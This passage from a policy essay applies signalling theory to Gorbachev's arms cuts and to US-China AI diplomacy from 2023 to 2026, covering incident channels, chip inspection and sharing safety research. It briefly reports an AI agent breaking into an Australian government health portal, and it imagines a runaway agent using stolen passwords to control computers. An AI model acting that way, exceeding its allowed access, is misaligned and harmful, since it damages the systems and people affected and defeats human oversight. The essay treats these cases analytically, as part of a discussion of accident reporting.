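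Sceptics outside the government had more specific doubts. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation noted that the cut would still leave the Soviet Union with more than twice as many people under arms as the United States, and that a shortage of recruits was already making a force of 5.1 million hard to maintain. It also asked whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or construction brigades. These were good questions because the answers would help show whether the Soviet Union was making a real concession or just a convenient one. The National Intelligence Council reported in October 1989 that the withdrawals were going ahead as promised and would significantly reduce the fighting power of Soviet forces in eastern Europe.

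By then American opinion had only partly shifted. In a US intelligence estimate from April 1989, some analysts thought Gorbachev wanted a breathing space and that Moscow might return to its old behaviour once the economy recovered. Others saw a lasting change in how Soviet leaders understood their country's interests. In May Bush said a new relationship "must be earned", and in September he signed a directive calling for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could reverse only at great cost.

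Bowen attributes this combination of belief and doubt to the risks Gorbachev took at home. He told the Soviet Politburo that the cuts would be unilateral, but kept the numbers from most of its members because he feared opposition from them and the army. American officials could see that he was risking his position, so they believed he meant what he said. But the same risk made them fear that hardliners would remove him and rebuild the army. This worry was sensible, since Savranskaya and Blanton write that the cuts angered many officers and that this anger contributed to the attempted coup of August 1991.

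A costly signal may therefore reassure a rival about one leader but not about the country. Bush's view of Soviet intentions began to change around his meeting with Gorbachev in Malta in December 1989. In the preceding months, communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe, the Berlin Wall had opened, and Soviet troops had not intervened. Any successor to Gorbachev who wanted to regain control of those countries would have had to reconquer them.

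Savranskaya and Blanton think Bush's caution wasted at least a year in which far deeper arms cuts were possible. They point out that he did not sign a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until July 1991, though much of it was ready when he took office. Once each side believed the other, Osgood's method worked quickly. That September, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev reciprocated within days.

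### Did weakness end the Cold War?

Many people think Gorbachev cut arms because the Soviet economy could no longer support the arms race, and that trust had little to do with it. Wittner quotes Bush's claim in 1992 that American policy had been "peace through strength" and that "it worked". Gorbachev and two of his advisers, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American military power had intimidated them. Both sides had a motive for their account, since Bush was running for re-election and Gorbachev, as a former leader, was unlikely to want to say that he had surrendered.

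The evidence for economic pressure is strong. Gorbachev told the Politburo in November 1988 that the country spent "over twice as much as the US" on military needs. He refused to publish the figures because he feared they would discredit his new foreign policy. MacEachin had correctly predicted that Gorbachev would have to reduce the military's share of the country's resources.

Economic need makes a concession less informative. In the worked example, an expansionist would make the concession with probability 0.2. If economic trouble increased that probability to 0.6, the state's confidence would rise only from 64% to 67%, barely enough for it to hold back. The more sceptical American analysts argued essentially this in April 1989, and it was a reasonable inference from the cuts alone.

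But the need to save money does not explain everything Gorbachev did. MacEachin knew about the economic problems and still did not expect a cut of this size. A leader who only wanted savings could have disbanded construction brigades at home, kept the assault units in Germany and continued to refuse inspectors. Soviet weakness also does not fully explain why American leaders became less afraid. After the cut, the Soviet Union would still have had about 4.6 million people under arms and thousands of nuclear weapons, and a declining power can be dangerous. The way Gorbachev made the cuts, and the later decision not to use force in eastern Europe, gave American leaders better reasons to relax.

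If economic weakness was the main cause of Gorbachev's arms cuts, the Soviet case is still a good guide to how a government should judge a rival's concessions, but it is less useful for predicting whether a rival will make any. Gorbachev was losing a contest his country could not afford, and a government that believes it can keep up has much less reason to risk concessions. Supporters of the deterrence model can also fairly argue that years of Western military spending helped to put him in that position.

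### Large enough to persuade, large enough to exploit

The main danger of reassurance is that a concession large enough to convince a rival may also be large enough for the rival to exploit. This is why Sebastian Rosato thinks states rarely disarm enough to prove peaceful intentions. But Kydd argued that a suitable concession always exists, and his model gives a way to calculate how large it must be.

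Two states meet twice. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give these payoffs for the second meeting.

| | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking state** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Expansionist state** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The first meeting has the same payoffs multiplied by *s*, which measures how much is at stake. Each state thinks the other is security-seeking with probability *t*, and a security-seeking state will hold back in the second meeting only if its rival held back in the first.

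An expansionist that holds back in the first meeting to appear peaceful loses *s* compared with racing, whatever its rival does. But it has a probability *t* of fooling a security-seeking rival and gaining 2 in the second meeting, so it will hold back if *s* is less than 2*t*. A security-seeking state that holds back gains *s* + 2 if its rival is also security-seeking and loses *s* if not, so the risk is worth taking if *t*(*s* + 2) is at least (1 − *t*)*s*.

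If *t* is 1/3, the expansionist state stops pretending once *s* passes 2/3, and the security-seeking state remains willing to make the concession until *s* reaches 2. Any concession between those limits is convincing and worth the risk. If *t* is 0.1, the limits are 0.2 and 0.25. A suitable concession still exists, as Kydd said, but a government would have to judge its size almost exactly.

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all students, who played the game for money. Players with security-seeking payoffs sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were low and nearly 85% when they were highest, so cooperation was better evidence of security-seeking when more was at stake. Pairs of security-seekers cooperated most often when the first-round stakes were moderate. But even when players had a two-in-three chance of facing another security-seeker,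 these pairs cooperated in the second round at most 54% of the time. When the chance was one in three, they failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes.

Many players were more suspicious than the odds justified, and it cost them money. In one version with high trust, holding back in the first round earned an average of 91 cents and racing earned 65. Experienced officials might judge the odds better than students, but they would also face higher stakes and rivals who worked hard to deceive them.

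Gorbachev could make a convincing concession more safely than most leaders could. Soviet nuclear weapons would have deterred an invasion even if he had cut the army far more deeply, so he could give up tanks that frightened western Europe without exposing his country to attack. A state lacks that protection if its security depends on what it offers to give up.

Even so, few governments would want to repeat the outcome. Three years after Gorbachev's United Nations speech, Germany had reunited inside NATO and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The causes were mostly internal, including the nationalist movements that his reforms had allowed to grow, and the United States did not use his arms cuts to attack. But other leaders may notice mainly that Gorbachev made concessions and then lost his country. Dario Amodei's talk of an "eternal 1991" gives Chinese leaders a reason to read the history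 that way.

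## US–China AI talks as reassurance, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have been discussing AI since 2023, but neither government has offered the other anything like Gorbachev's troop cuts. They have signed a declaration, promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and agreed to warn each other about accidents. Over the same three years, the United States tightened its chip controls several times, and China kept building a chip industry that would not depend on American suppliers.

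How much evidence a friendly step must provide depends on what the other side already believes. In the opening section's game, a state holds back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. American officials who were 64% sure that China was security-seeking would need to see only a step that a security-seeking China was 1.125 times as likely to take as an expansionist one. Officials who were 20% sure would need a step that was eight times as likely from a security-seeking China.

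### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. China, the United States and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on the risks, but the declaration did not require them to do or stop anything. The next day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to test new models before release.

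An expansionist China would have signed the declaration just as readily, since signing gave it a place in the talks and required no concessions. At a later summit in Paris, in February 2025, China signed a statement on AI and the United States refused. The refusal came from a new administration that disliked regulation, so it revealed little about whether the United States would exploit a rival's restraint, and China's signatures revealed no more about China's intentions.

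Biden and Xi agreed later in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round while Biden was in office. Taking part in the talks also did not show that either state had peaceful aims, because an expansionist state would also want to hear what the other side's experts were worried about.

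In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing, because this had been its policy since 2022. China had not made the commitment before and may have given up slightly more. Rendall and colleagues think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it might have wanted that option. But the statement was weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because an expansionist government has as much reason as a peaceful one to prevent a faulty program from starting a nuclear war, and neither side offered to let the other verify its compliance.

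### Three summits in a year

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry said afterwards that they had agreed to hold talks on it between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing on AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists less friendly American actions from around the same time. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of stealing advanced AI on an "industrial scale", and the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces. An expansionist government could have agreed to talks without giving anything up, so Beijing could learn more about American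 intentions from these actions than from the agreement.

The talks began in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside trade, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. Five months earlier, Bessent had objected to Bernie Sanders inviting Chinese scientists to discuss AI. After the New York talks, Xi visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

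| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
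| **Accidents** | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference could affect what the incident channel covers. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and in that sense the channel would cover an ordinary software agent that broke into a foreign computer. But if the term means AI far more capable than people, the channel might not cover today's systems.

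Neither text defines an incident, requires anyone to report one or provides for checking a report. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough and what each side would tell the other. Kratsios soon warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

An expansionist China would have accepted these terms, because it could learn from American warnings and decide case by case whether to send its own. The agreement may have hurt Trump a little politically, since he had called warnings about AI a hoax less than two weeks earlier. But he had little to fear from his supporters, who mostly favoured regulating AI.

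On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight. Six days later the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent reported the most concrete result, telling an interviewer that the leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major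 military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Because the promise is unwritten and leaves "major" undefined, it commits neither side to much.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue on time, since AsiaOne mentions only the leaders' discussion. By December the two presidents had met three times and expected to meet again in Miami, but they had not published a limit on any AI system.

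None of the six steps since Bletchley required either government to take a serious risk. If we generously assume that a security-seeking China was 10% more likely than an expansionist one to take each step, an American official who began 50% sure that China was security-seeking would end up 64% sure. Even that is too high, since an expansionist government posing as peaceful would have taken all six.

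### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Gorbachev's offers were persuasive partly because Americans could check them. An SS-20 missile was about 16 metres long, and destroying one removed it for good. DeepSeek's R1, at roughly 700 gigabytes, fits on a portable drive, so a government could delete such a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues add that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so even an honest government might not know how much it was giving up.

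Promises about military AI are also hard to check because it overlaps with civilian AI. An army that promised not to build a model for finding software flaws could use a commercial one instead.

Reagan and Gorbachev controlled the missiles they bargained over, whereas most of the best AI belongs to companies. The US government would need the companies' consent, or a new law, to let Chinese inspectors into their data centres. It may not even know what has gone wrong inside them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and Information Age reported that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. A rival government might wait even longer than a friendly one to hear of such a breach.

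The 1987 missile treaty gave the two sides three years to destroy their missiles, but the leading country in AI may be only months ahead. A pause long enough to convince its rival could then use up the whole lead. There may therefore be few concessions that are both convincing and safe, and neither government can accurately measure what it is conceding.

### Safety research and nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks, which prevent anyone without the code from setting them off. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, and one described the idea in a public speech in 1962. They could not check whether Soviet engineers would use the idea, but sharing it made sense because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans whatever Soviet leaders intended.

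The AI equivalents include methods for testing whether a model deceives its users and for stopping an agent from exceeding its instructions. Sharing these methods would reveal little about a government's aims, because even an expansionist state wants its rival's systems to stay under control. As with the locks, the recipient could test the method, but the government that shared it could not see whether the recipient used it.

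AI safety research is easier to exploit than the locks were, because a better way of controlling a model can also make it more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly as a safety technique, and OpenAI then used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. A good test of whether a model can help someone design a virus may also contain clues about how to design one. Reports of safety methods that failed would be less risky to share, since they help the other side avoid a mistake without improving its product.

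The recipient may be suspicious too. When the United States considered helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after 2001, Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons. Publishing the code of an AI safety tool would let Chinese engineers look for such a switch, but criminals and other governments could also read the code.

### Inspectors in the data centre

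Agreeing to inspection would reveal more about a government's intentions than agreeing to any other measure proposed for AI, because a government secretly trying to build superintelligence first would be very reluctant to accept it. The same was true of inspections of Soviet missiles.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because few factories can make the best ones and large data centres use enough power to be noticed. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should regularly record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare the records from a random sample of chips with what the owner had declared. If 1% of a country's chips had been used for a forbidden project, a sample of only 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

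But sampling can only detect misuse of chips that inspectors know about. To learn how many chips exist, inspectors would have to track them from the factory onwards, much as American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant. This was simpler when nearly all the best chips came from Taiwan. As China makes more of its own, inspectors would also have to watch Chinese factories, which the export controls have given China a strong reason to build.

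Inspections can also be used for spying. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. A visitor to a data centre might copy a model or learn how its owners trained it, and would certainly learn where to aim a missile or a cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements. A program might read a data centre's records, report only whether the owner had broken the rules and then erase what it had read. Each government would still have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the program.

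A verification device that only one side controls is likely to increase distrust. In 2025 American lawmakers proposed that exported chips should report their location, and Chinese regulators cited such proposals when they summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors. The two governments could instead begin with reciprocal visits to a few older data centres, where visitors would find little worth stealing and both sides could learn whether the method works.

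### Reporting accidents

A government that reports an accident admits a weakness. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that disclosure can make everyone safer, but it puts whoever discloses at a disadvantage and may show attackers where to strike. Reports could therefore be better evidence of good intentions than anything the two governments have agreed so far. A prompt report of an accident that the other side had not noticed would be the most informative.

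Outsiders can check some reports but not others. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, Soviet authorities announced nothing for nearly three days, until after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers also leaves traces abroad, but one that goes wrong inside a laboratory may leave none that foreigners can see.

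A government could also exploit the channel by passing off an attack as an accident. Suppose a Chinese power grid fails and officials in Beijing think there is a 30% chance that the United States attacked it. Washington then sends a message blaming a company's runaway agent. If Washington would send such a message after 60% of real accidents and 30% of attacks, their estimate falls to 18%. If it would send one equally often after both, the estimate stays at 30%.

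By the same numbers, a channel creates a danger if one side fails to use it. If no message comes, the estimated chance of an attack rises to 43%, because Beijing expected to hear about an accident. But the company may simply not have told Washington yet. A channel between governments would therefore work much better if each government required its companies to report serious accidents within hours.

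### Military limits and milder words

A military limit reassures a rival when it rules out something an aggressor would want. Gorbachev's withdrawal of river-crossing units did so, but a promise to keep people in charge of "major" military decisions doesn't, because any government wants its own people in charge. The promise would also be very hard to verify. A foreign observer cannot tell whether an officer who approves a target in two seconds has made a decision or just pressed a button, and an army could switch its software back to automatic in a crisis. Warships have for decades carried guns that automatically fire on incoming missiles, and neither the US nor the Chinese navy is likely to give them up.

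A Chinese promise to keep hackers and AI agents out of American civilian infrastructure would be more reassuring. In 2024 American security agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks of American power, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt those systems in a war. An expansionist China that expected to fight over Taiwan would be reluctant to give up that access. American engineers could look for violations in their own networks without entering China, but they might miss well-hidden intruders, and China could withdraw only the ones it expected them to find. Washington would presumably have to make the same promise in return.

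Softer public language is the easiest measure to check, since anyone can listen, and the hardest to exploit, since the speaker gives up nothing of military value. Because the speaker gives up so little, it also reveals very little about their intentions. Sullivan's milder words in April 2023 did not placate Beijing while the chip controls stayed in place. ChinaTechNews.com reports that the rhetoric on both sides cooled in September 2026, after Trump had called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy". But on 20 November Bessent again argued that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

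Milder language might still help indirectly, because Chinese opponents of safety rules would lose a useful quotation. It would be evidence of American intentions only if the speaker risked something by using it. Chinese officials would notice, for example, if a president took the political risk of telling his own party that the United States could accept a smaller lead in AI.

### Do talks buy time?

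Sceptics argue that talks help whoever is behind. China is short of advanced chips, so any delay in new controls gives its chipmakers time to catch up. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team. Such efforts worked in the trade truce of November 2025, when the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklists to the subsidiaries of companies on them.

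The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for trusting a rival's promises. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme behind a network of apparently civilian laboratories. The treaty had no inspections, and the same equipment could make vaccines or weapons. Civilian AI work could hide military work in the same way. The United States had already given up biological weapons because it saw little military use for them, so Soviet cheating harmed it less than cheating on an AI agreement might.

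This is a strong argument against an unverified slowdown, because China could secretly carry on. But the 2026 agreements do not require anyone to pause, so China has no restraint to exploit. The prospect of a summit also did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls three days before Shenzhen. Talks can also benefit the side that is ahead. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

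Zhang and Du agree with the sceptics that fear of losing ground will keep both countries from slowing down, but argue that the United States can cooperate on accidents without trusting China or sharing its best models. Both countries have an interest in stopping a runaway agent before it spreads through software that they and others use. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any nuclear accident that might cause a detonation, even though both were still adding warheads.

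The claim that no trust is needed is slightly too strong, because a warning is useless if the recipient assumes it is a trick. But a warning can include details the recipient can test. If Washington tells Beijing which stolen passwords an agent is using and which computers it controls, Chinese engineers can check the details within minutes and shut the agent out, whatever they think of American motives.

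The channel also has to stay open when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine test messages and regular meetings of the same officials could build that habit.

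Regular US–China meetings on AI accidents now depend on trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry described the September discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapses and either government cancels the consultations in protest, a tariff dispute could end the AI meetings too.
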